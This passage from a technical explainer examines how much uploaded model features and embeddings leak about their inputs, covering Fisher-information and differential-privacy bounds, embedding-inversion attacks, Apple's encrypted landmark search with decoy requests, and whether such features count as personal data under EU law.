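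At larger privacy budgets, a better design can recover some of the lost utility. *Differentially Private and Communication Efficient Large Language Model Split Inference* (2026) randomly rounds a prompt's token embeddings, which keeps them closer to the originals than Gaussian noise does at the same budget. *Split-and-Denoise* (2023) denoises the server's output on the user's device with a small network that can use the original input and the noise level. This doesn't weaken the guarantee, since the server never receives the denoised result.

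### Limiting the accuracy of any estimate

Fisher information measures how strongly the upload responds to small changes in the input, relative to the noise. Suppose an encoder multiplies a pixel's brightness x by 3 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.6. An attacker who divides the result by 3 gets x with a typical error of 0.2. The Fisher information is the slope squared divided by the noise variance, 9/0.36 = 25, and its reciprocal, 0.04, is the attacker's mean squared error. By a classical result, the Cramér–Rao bound, no unbiased estimate can do better. (An estimate is unbiased if its errors average out to zero over the noise.)

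Maeng, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Bounding the Invertibility of Privacy-preserving Instance Encoding using Fisher Information*, applied this to whole encoders. Let J be the table of slopes, with one entry for each combination of feature and pixel, and let d be the number of pixel values. The Fisher information is now a matrix:

I(x) = JᵀJ / σ²

The sum of its diagonal entries, divided by d, is a single score called dFIL. For any unbiased attacker,

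mean squared error ≥ 1/dFIL

A designer can pick a target for dFIL and solve for σ. J has to exist everywhere, so the encoder needs smooth operations instead of operations like ReLU, which have sharp corners. The formula also assumes that σ doesn't depend on the photograph. If a device chose σ separately for each photograph, the amount of noise would itself reveal something about the photograph.

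Real attackers are rarely unbiased. Suppose the attacker in the one-pixel example knows that brightness follows a bell curve with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Always answering 0.5 gives a mean squared error of 0.01, a quarter of the supposed minimum, without even looking at the upload. Maeng and colleagues therefore add the information in the prior, a matrix S that is large when inputs are predictable:

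average squared error ≥ 1 / (average dFIL + Tr(S)/d)

Tr(S) is the sum of the diagonal entries of S. For the single pixel, S is 1/0.1² = 100, so the bound becomes 1/(25 + 100) = 0.008. The best possible attacker achieves this bound exactly.

Nobody knows S for photographs. Like the conditional-entropy bound described earlier, this bound depends on a property of all possible photographs. Maeng and colleagues estimated S with a neural network, after adding noise to the sample images to make the estimate stable. When they added very little of this noise, one of their attacks reconstructed images more accurately than the estimated bound allowed. They recommend treating an inexact bound as a guideline.

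### Accuracy at each noise level

They then tested how much accuracy a classifier loses at 1/dFIL = 10 and at the stronger setting of 100. "Plain" means they only added noise. "Adapted" means they also trained the network with noise, squeezed the features into fewer channels, and penalised encoders that would need a lot of noise. The photographs are from CIFAR-10, and the text task is to decide whether a film review is positive.

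| Task and cut | No noise | Plain, 10 | Plain, 100 | Adapted, 10 | Adapted, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, early | 92.7% | 10.7% | 10.1% | 74.4% | 58.0% |
| Photographs, middle | 92.7% | 22.1% | 12.9% | 91.4% | 84.3% |
| Photographs, late | 92.7% | 78.5% | 33.5% | 92.4% | 87.6% |
| Reviews, early | 91.0% | 50.8% | 49.1% | 82.8% | 81.9% |
| Reviews, middle | 91.0% | 76.6% | 61.9% | 83.0% | 82.2% |
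| Reviews, late | 91.0% | 90.3% | 82.7% | 83.0% | 82.8% |

An adapted network can therefore keep nearly all its accuracy on photographs if the device runs enough layers. On reviews, the adaptations themselves lowered accuracy by about eight points, so plain noise gave higher accuracy at the late cut with the weaker setting.

Always guessing the average photograph gives an error much smaller than 10 or 100, so a real attacker would not make errors as large as these settings. The settings mean that the upload adds little, per pixel, to what the attacker already knew. But a CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 values, so a dFIL of 0.1 allows a total Fisher information of 307, all of which could concern one combination of pixels. An attacker could then learn that combination to within about 0.06. This helps explain how the server can still recognise the class. It also means that a good score doesn't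 rule out leaking some other specific fact, such as who is in the picture.

Attacks on the review classifier perfectly reconstructed the sentence "it's a charming and often affecting journey" when almost no noise was added. They still recovered most of its words at 1/dFIL = 1, but produced gibberish at 1/dFIL = 10.

Maeng and colleagues also compared their method with differential privacy, setting each to guarantee the same minimum error against unbiased attackers. With a guaranteed mean squared error of 0.01, or a typical error of a tenth of the brightness range, accuracy on photographs was 87.5 per cent with their method and 33 per cent with differential privacy. The comparison covers only pixel error, but differential privacy also limits what an attacker can learn about everything else in the input.

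*Quantifying Privacy Leakage in Split Inference via Fisher-Approximated Shannon Information Analysis* (2025) converts the same quantity into an estimate of how much information the strongest attacker gains. *InfoDecom* (2025) uses the 2023 method as a baseline for a newer defence.

### Tighter bounds in 2026

The 2023 bound depends only on the total amount of information, regardless of how it is spread across pixels. Suppose an encoder reveals one pixel accurately, with a Fisher information of 99, and another not at all, and the prior contributes 1 for each. The bound on the average error is then 2/(99 + 0 + 2), or about 0.02. If both pixels follow bell curves, the best attacker's mean squared error is 0.01 on the first pixel and 1 on the second, for an average of 0.505.

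In August 2026, Hwang and colleagues published a bound that gives the right answer here:

average squared error ≥ (1/d) Tr((E[I(x)] + S)⁻¹)

E[I(x)] is the Fisher information matrix averaged over inputs. Because the matrix is inverted before its diagonal entries are summed, a direction that the encoder hides well contributes fully to the sum, even when the encoder reveals other directions clearly.

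Hwang and colleagues also derived a bound for encoders that add no noise, for which the 2023 bound is always zero. The new bound counts only directions that the encoder ignores in every photograph, and is 0.5 in the two-pixel example. Real networks seldom ignore a direction completely, so they treated a direction as ignored if its strength was below a ten-thousandth of the strongest. With a cutoff of a hundredth, attacks beat the bound, and with no cutoff the bound held but was very loose. Choosing the cutoff by checking which attacks beat the bound makes the result depend partly on known attacks, which a proof is supposed to avoid.

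With the chosen cutoff, the bounds held in every test on handwritten digits and small photographs. The gap between the bound and the attack's measured error was widest for deep, trained encoders, which could be due to a loose bound or a weak attack. The gap was wider still for a version that bounds LPIPS, the perceptual distance, instead of pixel error.

Hwang and colleagues also found a limit to what any bound can guarantee for simple images. The server needs to learn which digit someone wrote, and an attacker who learns only that can return the average image of the digit, which often looks much like the original. Hwang and colleagues argue that if a paper reports accurate digit recognition but reconstructions worse than the average image, its attack was probably too weak.

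### Protecting only nearby inputs

Distance-based privacy relaxes the demand that all inputs look alike. It lets the budget grow with the distance between two inputs:

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^(ε·distance(x, x′)) · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S]

A server can then tell a cat from a lorry but has difficulty distinguishing two similar cats. *FedXDS* (2026) uses a guarantee of this kind for image features that organisations share during training. A related version, which *Inference Privacy* (2024) also uses, protects only pairs of inputs closer than a set radius R.

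Singh and colleagues applied the radius version to images. Their system first compresses each picture to 8 or 10 numbers, so that the distance between two pictures' numbers roughly reflects how alike the pictures are. The device then calculates how sharply the encoder's output can change near this input. If this exceeds an agreed limit, the device uploads nothing. Otherwise, it adds noise in proportion to that limit. This took 2 seconds per digit and 3.5 seconds per face on an ordinary processor. The table, from Singh and colleagues' supplement, gives the server's accuracy. Guessing would score about 10 per cent on digits and 50 per cent on faces.

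| ε | Digits, all pairs protected | Digits, nearby pairs | Faces, all pairs | Faces, nearby pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.8% | 51.4% | 50.4% | 65.0% |
| 2 | 13.2% | 75.1% | 53.5% | 69.0% |
| 5 | 19.3% | 89.1% | 57.6% | 71.8% |
| No noise | 91.0% | 92.9% | 72.5% | 73.0% |

The same ε gives a much weaker guarantee in the "nearby" columns. Singh and colleagues also set δ to 0.05, which is 5,000 times the value in the worked example. They chose R by looking at sample images, and Hwang and colleagues object that distances in a compressed space often have no meaning a person could interpret. Two "nearby" faces might belong to the same person or to different people.

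The noise also did little against an actual attack on faces. At the radius used in the table, lowering ε from 10 to 1 reduced the SSIM of reconstructions only from 0.519 to 0.481. Compressing each face to 10 numbers had probably already removed most of the detail.

In *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks*, Tsai, Hsiao and colleagues (2026) tested distance-based noise on text embeddings against vec2text, the attack described earlier. They compared adding equal noise in every direction with their own method, SPARSE, which learns which of an embedding's numbers depend most on the words a user wants to hide and adds more noise to those. They measured utility by how well the embeddings matched human judgements of whether two sentences mean the same thing.

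| ε | Sensitive words recovered, equal noise | Utility, equal noise | Sensitive words recovered, SPARSE | Utility, SPARSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.4% | 29.3 | 4.3% | 34.1 |
| 10 | 22.3% | 60.7 | 19.3% | 65.3 |
| 20 | 38.2% | 72.5 | 37.0% | 73.3 |
| 40 | 48.5% | 74.0 | 47.5% | 74.2 |
| No noise | 60.1% | 74.3 | 60.1% | 74.3 |

SPARSE helps most when the noise is strong. At ε = 20, the embeddings keep nearly all their utility, but vec2text still recovers more than a third of the sensitive words.

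Vec2text also seems to be a poor test of how well strong noise protects text. At ε = 5 with SPARSE, a simple network that only predicts which words are present recovered 17.6 per cent of the sensitive words, four times as many as vec2text. In hospital notes at ε = 10, vec2text got the patient's sex right 28 per cent of the time, which is worse than a coin toss, so this low score reflects a failing attack.

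### Large budgets and failed attacks

Privacy budgets that preserve utility often provide almost no formal guarantee. At ε = 10, the guarantee allows an upload to be 22,000 times as likely under one text as under another whose embedding is one unit away. An attacker who initially gave the right text a one-in-a-thousand chance could become 96 per cent sure of it without violating the guarantee.

Defenders reply that attacks fail in practice even at such settings. In *Towards Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model*, Yoon, Park and colleagues (2026) use ε = 75, for which the corresponding factor has 33 digits. The user's device encodes a prompt, averages the vectors of each group of four tokens, adds noise and uploads the result. The server's language model, trained on noisy vectors, answers without seeing the text.

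In their attacks on medical prompts, reconstructions overlapped little with the originals (ROUGE-L scores below 0.25). The attacker recovered 10 per cent of the symptoms and under 1 per cent of the ages. In one example, a 27-year-old man with chronic pancreatitis was reconstructed as a 28-year-old woman with asthma. Legal prompts scored higher, at 0.41, partly because many open with the same long instruction.

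These results are evidence, because a guarantee only sets an upper limit on leakage, and a loose limit doesn't prove that anything leaks. But the main attacker trained on vectors without noise and was tested on noisy ones. Yoon and colleagues report that the pattern held for stronger attackers. The server did train on noisy vectors, and it correctly answered 59.2 per cent of the questions in the same medical collection, which ask for a diagnosis based on the patient's symptoms and history. The vectors must therefore contain more about the patient's condition than the attack extracted.

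The noise also lowered average accuracy on three medical and legal collections, from 92.9 to 73.1 per cent. Fan and Wang had similarly found that noise strong enough to stop their attack on hidden states also spoiled the model's answers.

At such budgets, the evidence for safety is that the attacks failed, as it is for a trained encoder with no guarantee. Values of ε also aren't comparable between systems, because they depend on the scale of the embeddings. For example, ε = 10 for embeddings of length 1 is equivalent to ε = 1 for embeddings of length 10. In Tsai and colleagues' mechanism, the noise added to an embedding of 768 numbers has an average length of 768/ε, or about 77 at ε = 10. That much noise would have made embeddings of length 1 less useful than the table shows, so the test probably used a different scale.

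### Uploading the same input again

If a camera filming an unchanging scene adds new noise to each frame's features, the server can average the uploads to remove most of the noise. At 30 frames a second, the camera uploads 10,000 frames in under six minutes, and averaging them reduces the noise in the worked example from 19.4 to 0.19 per feature.

Differential privacy accounts for repeated uploads by adding up their budgets, so four uploads at ε = 0.5 count as at most ε = 2. Gaussian noise allows a tighter bound, because averaging four uploads is equivalent to receiving one with half the noise, for which the formula gives ε = 1. Distance-based budgets also add up, as *Gradual Release of Sensitive Data under Differential Privacy* (2015) explains for a closely related definition.

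Fisher information adds up directly. After n uploads of the same input, the version of the bound in Maeng and colleagues' appendix becomes

average squared error ≥ 1 / (n × average dFIL + Tr(S)/d)

A system set to 1/dFIL = 100 therefore has a value of only 1 after a hundred uploads. The 2026 bound also falls, but it stays above zero if the encoder doesn't use some directions of the input at all. In the two-pixel example, it drops from 0.505 towards 0.5, because repeated uploads can't reveal a pixel that the encoder never used. Without noise, an encoder sends identical features each time, so exact repeats give the server no new information.

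A device could save its noisy features and send the same copy whenever the input recurs. Stored embeddings already work this way if the owner adds noise once, before uploading them. A live camera is harder to protect because consecutive frames are rarely identical. Each frame would get fresh noise, so the server could still combine the noisy features to estimate what the frames have in common.

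## Uploading encrypted features: Apple's landmark search

Adding noise to features hides them from the server as well as from an attacker, so stronger protection usually makes the server's answers less accurate. Homomorphic encryption avoids this tradeoff by letting the server compute on encrypted numbers and return an encrypted result that only the user's device can read. The method is slow, but Apple uses it in Enhanced Visual Search, which lets people search their photo libraries for landmarks. Someone who types "Golden Gate Bridge" can find photos of the bridge even if they have no saved location.

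Apple treats the image embeddings behind this service as sensitive. Asi, Boemer and colleagues (2024), who describe the search method in *Wally*, warn that a server could invert the embedding of a personal photo. They also say that embeddings can reveal up to 92 per cent of the original data. That figure seems to come from vec2text's exact recovery of short text passages, so it doesn't measure how well Apple's image embeddings can be inverted.

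### From a photograph to a landmark's name

Apple describes the process in a technical account:

1. A model on the phone looks for a region of the photograph that may contain a landmark.
2. If it finds one, the phone computes an embedding of that region and rounds each number to 8 bits, which reduces the upload and the server's work.
3. Apple's index of landmarks has many sections, each holding similar embeddings. The phone stores the centre of every section and picks the section closest to the photograph's embedding.
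4. The phone encrypts the embedding, attaches the section number and sends both through a relay. Another company runs the relay, which hides the phone's IP address from Apple.
5. The server compares the encrypted embedding with the landmarks in that section. It returns encrypted similarity scores and the names of the candidates.
6. The phone decrypts the scores. A small model combines them with other clues, such as location data on the phone and each landmark's popularity, and the phone saves the most likely name with the photograph.

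Apple's *About Enhanced Visual Search in Photos*, a page for users, adds that Apple doesn't store the requests or link them to an account. The embedding's protection doesn't depend on Apple keeping these promises, because the decryption key never leaves the phone.

### One encrypted inner product

The server measures similarity with an inner product. Suppose the photograph's embedding is (3, 2) and a landmark's is (4, 1). Their inner product is 3 × 4 + 2 × 1 = 14. The server must compute this score for the phone without learning the 3 or the 2 in the photograph's embedding.

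In this toy version, all arithmetic wraps around at 10,000, so only the last four digits count. The phone's secret key is 57. To encrypt a number m, the phone picks a random number a and a small random error e, and sends the pair

(a, 57a + 100m + e)

The server knows the landmark's numbers, so it can multiply each encrypted pair by the matching number and add the results.

| Step | a | Disguised number |
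|---|---|---|
| Phone encrypts 3, using a = 812 and e = 2 | 812 | 6,586 |
| Phone encrypts 2, using a = 345 and e = −1 | 345 | 9,864 |
| Server multiplies the encrypted 3 by 4 | 3,248 | 6,344 |
| Server multiplies the encrypted 2 by 1 | 345 | 9,864 |
| Server adds the two products | 3,593 | 6,208 |

The phone receives the last row. It multiplies 3,593 by 57, which wraps around to 4,801, and subtracts this from 6,208. That leaves 1,407, and the nearest multiple of 100 is 1,400, so the score is 14. The extra 7 is the accumulated error, 4 × 2 − 1.

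Without the errors, a server that knew one of the phone's numbers could solve for the key with simple algebra, as attackers can with a secret rotation. Even with them, anyone could break the toy version by trying every possible key. Asi and colleagues use a key with 4,096 coefficients, and Apple rates its own settings at 128 bits of security, even against quantum computers.

Each encryption also uses fresh random numbers, so two encryptions of the same embedding look unrelated. Apple's server therefore can't detect which embeddings match, unlike a server holding rotated embeddings.

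One encrypted message holds thousands of numbers, and the server works on all of them at once. On a single processor core, Asi and colleagues could multiply an encrypted message by unencrypted numbers in 0.02 milliseconds, while multiplying two encrypted messages took 2.5 milliseconds. Apple's server has the landmarks' embeddings in unencrypted form, so it can use the faster operation for the comparison.

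### What the index section reveals

The server has to read the section number to find the right section, and that number roughly describes the photograph. If one section mostly held mosques, for example, a request for it would suggest that the user had photographed a mosque.

Searching the whole index every time would reveal nothing, but it would take far more computation. Asi and colleagues tested their method on 3.2 million text passages in 256 sections. They estimated that 10,000 processor cores could answer about 26,000 searches a second if each search used one section, compared with 909 for an earlier system that searches the whole index.

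Each phone sends decoys as well as real requests. For each decoy, the phone picks a section at random and encrypts zeros in place of an embedding. The server can't distinguish the encrypted zeros from a real encrypted embedding. Each phone sends its requests at random moments within a set period, during which many other phones are also searching. It uses new keys every time, because a repeated key would show that two requests came from the same phone.

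The server therefore sees only the total number of requests for each section. If 40 requests arrive for the section with mosques, the server has no count of the decoys among them, so it can't determine whether a particular user sent a real one.

Decoys provide differential privacy, introduced earlier, without its usual loss of accuracy. The real request still contains the correct embedding and section number, and the phone discards the answers to its decoys. The search can still miss the best match because it covers only one section of the index, but this would happen without decoys too.

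Apple sets ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.000001 for each user's photo library. Ignoring δ, someone who initially thought two possible sets of requests equally likely could become at most 69 per cent sure of either. Asi and colleagues tested a stricter setting, ε = 0.1, and calculated that with 500,000 phones and 256 sections, each phone would need fewer than two decoys on average. Repeated searches increase the total ε, and Apple doesn't state what period its 0.8 covers.

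The new keys make up most of each request. In a test with a million database entries and 500,000 phones, a search used an average of 0.36 megabytes of upload and 0.04 megabytes of download, including decoys. An unencrypted embedding of 192 8-bit numbers would take 192 bytes.

The guarantee also depends on enough phones sending decoys, although Asi and colleagues calculate that if one in ten sends none, the rest can compensate by sending 11 per cent more. It also requires that the relay's operator and Apple not pool their records. If they did, they could match section numbers to IP addresses, and each phone would be protected only by its own few decoys, though Apple still couldn't read the embeddings.

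### Switched on without asking

Apple released Enhanced Visual Search in October 2024 and enabled it by default, according to Kun's *FHE and the public*, which collects public reactions to the feature. The main criticism came at the end of that year, after the software developer Jeff Johnson found the setting already on. *Privacy of Photos.app's Enhanced Visual Search* (2025) gathers the early responses to his discovery.

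Johnson objected that Apple had "taken the choice out of my hands". Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, said it was frustrating to learn about a service and find "it's already been enabled on your phone". Vaultaire's *Does Apple Intelligence Scan Your Photos?*, which quotes both men, points out that neither disputed the encryption.

Apple's page for users explains the encryption, the decoys and the relay, and how to turn the feature off. 9to5Mac similarly defended the feature, calling its privacy design well thought out while acknowledging that users had to opt out. Neither explains why Apple didn't ask users before sending a request, though both address what Apple can learn from one.

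Encryption can prevent Apple from reconstructing a photograph, but users may still want to decide whether their phones send anything derived from private pictures. Asking their permission would not replace encryption, because an unencrypted embedding is just as easy to invert when the user has agreed to send it.

The choice also matters because users can't easily check the encryption themselves. Apple has published its encryption library, so outside experts can examine the method. But users still have to trust that the software on their phones uses the library as described, and that later updates will too.

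Turning the feature on by default has a technical justification, though Apple doesn't give it on its page. Each phone can send fewer decoys when more phones take part. Asking users first would probably have reduced participation, so each search would have needed more decoys. That explains why a designer might prefer the default, but it doesn't show that users would have agreed to it.

### Why a lookup is easier than a language model

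The landmark search suits homomorphic encryption because the phone does most of the work, leaving the server a simple comparison. The search can also run in the background, so a delay hardly matters.

Language models are much harder to run under encryption. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) reported that an encrypted version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters took 94.5 seconds to process a 128-token prompt on one H100, a powerful data-centre graphics processor, and 25.3 seconds on eight. Without encryption, a single H100 does the same work in a small fraction of a second. These times cover only processing the prompt, not generating a reply.

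The main obstacle is the error that protects the key. In the toy example, it grew from 2 to 7 during one inner product, and an error above 50 would have made the phone round to the wrong score. Every further multiplication brings the error closer to that limit. A landmark comparison multiplies the encrypted numbers only once, but a language model performs long chains of multiplications.

A server can continue such a chain by bootstrapping, which refreshes an encrypted message without decrypting it but takes a lot of computation. In *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, Kanpak and Unat (2026) ran GPT-2 Small, which has less than a fiftieth as many parameters as the Llama model, entirely under encryption. Their settings allowed 13 multiplications in a row between refreshes, and each refresh took 0.37 seconds on an H100.

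After several optimisations, producing one token still took 544 seconds and required 1,072 refreshes, which accounted for about 395 of those seconds. Processing the prompt had already taken 4,630 seconds. At 544 seconds per token, ten more tokens would take about an hour and a half.

Homomorphic encryption also supports only addition and multiplication. Language models use other operations, such as division and exponentials, which the server has to approximate with polynomials. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) fit these polynomials to the range of values seen in sample texts. They warn that an unusual prompt could produce values outside that range, where the approximation may be poor.

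Secure multi-party computation requires the parties to exchange a lot of data throughout the computation, as Fan and colleagues explain. For now, encrypted computation is practical for a narrow comparison like Apple's, but far too slow for a chatbot.

### Decrypting inside protected hardware

AI assistants often need a large model to read sensitive material. Cryptography Engineering's *Let's talk about AI and end-to-end encryption* (2025) gives the example of Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, which can operate within a user's private messages. Secure hardware lets a server process such material at close to normal speed, because the server decrypts the data before computing on it. The hardware is supposed to prevent anyone, including the server's operator, from seeing the data during the computation.

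Apple announced such a system, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024 for Apple Intelligence requests that are too demanding for the phone. The phone encrypts each request so that only certain servers can decrypt it. It sends the request only if those servers provide cryptographic proof that they are running software listed in a public log. Outside researchers can inspect that software. Apple designed the servers to delete the user's data after replying and to prevent its own staff from reading it.

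The system handles whole requests, but the same arrangement could protect uploaded features. The server could then run any network on them, without the polynomial approximations that encrypted computation needs.

The drawback is that the data exist in readable form inside the server. Users have to trust that Apple's chips work as described, that the inspected software has no flaw that leaks data, and that no one extracts the secret keys the chips use to prove what software they are running. An attacker with those keys could make an unprotected server pass the phone's check, and then read whatever the phone sent.

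None of these failures would expose an embedding in Enhanced Visual Search, because its server cannot decrypt one. Both systems still require users to trust the software on the phone, which handles the original data before encryption.

### Are uploaded features personal data?

In the European Union, the answer determines whether the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to an upload. Article 4 defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Deciding whether someone is identifiable requires considering "all the means reasonably likely to be used" to identify them, according to the test as restated in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026).

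Under this test, features that arrive with a customer's name or account number relate to an identified person even if nobody can reconstruct the input. Removing the name may not be enough to change that. In an experiment, the office sensor's features were enough to identify most of the speakers without revealing their words, and vec2text recovered most of the names in short hospital notes.

The words "reasonably likely" mean that the practical difficulty of an attack matters. The GDPR's recitals mention cost, time and available technology, including future developments. An attack that needs a few hundred training images and a free image generator therefore matters more than one that is possible only in theory. The same stored features could become personal data later, as attacks improve.

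The answer can differ between two organisations holding the same data. The EU's highest court ruled on this in September 2025 in EDPS v SRB (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P*, 2025). The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular. It passed some of them to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form, without the information needed to link them to their authors. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) found that the SRB should have told the authors about the transfer.

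The Court held that pseudonymised data may not be personal data for a recipient who can't identify the people concerned. But it also held that the SRB's duty to inform people depended on whether the SRB itself could identify them when it collected the comments, not on whether Deloitte could.

The case concerned a separate regulation for EU institutions, but that regulation defines personal data and pseudonymisation exactly as the GDPR does, according to Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation*. The reasoning should therefore also apply to companies that upload features.

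Suppose a clinic stores embeddings of patients' records with a cloud company. The embeddings are personal data for the clinic, which knows whose records they are. The company could argue that it can't identify anyone, but that argument is weak if the company can recover names by querying the encoder. Either way, the clinic would have to consider its duty to tell patients about the transfer.

Apple has a stronger argument for its encrypted embeddings, because its server has neither the key nor the user's account or IP address. However, Apple could still have a duty to inform users if it counts as the organisation responsible for processing the photographs on the phone. The ruling, like the dispute over Enhanced Visual Search, separates the question of whether a recipient can read the data or tell whose it is from the question of what users should be told.

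The law may still change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the definition of personal data so that data would not necessarily be personal just because someone could use them to identify a person. The EDPS objected that this would significantly narrow the concept (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). A compromise that member states discussed in September 2026 left the general definition unchanged. It would have stated that pseudonymised data are not personal data for an organisation that cannot identify the individual (Tar, 2026, *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise*).

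In October 2026 the member states agreed to keep the existing definition but clarify pseudonymisation and when a person counts as identifiable, as The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports. They can't start negotiating with the European Parliament until it has agreed its own position, so this is not yet law. For now, a company that uploads features has to apply the current test to each organisation that receives them.
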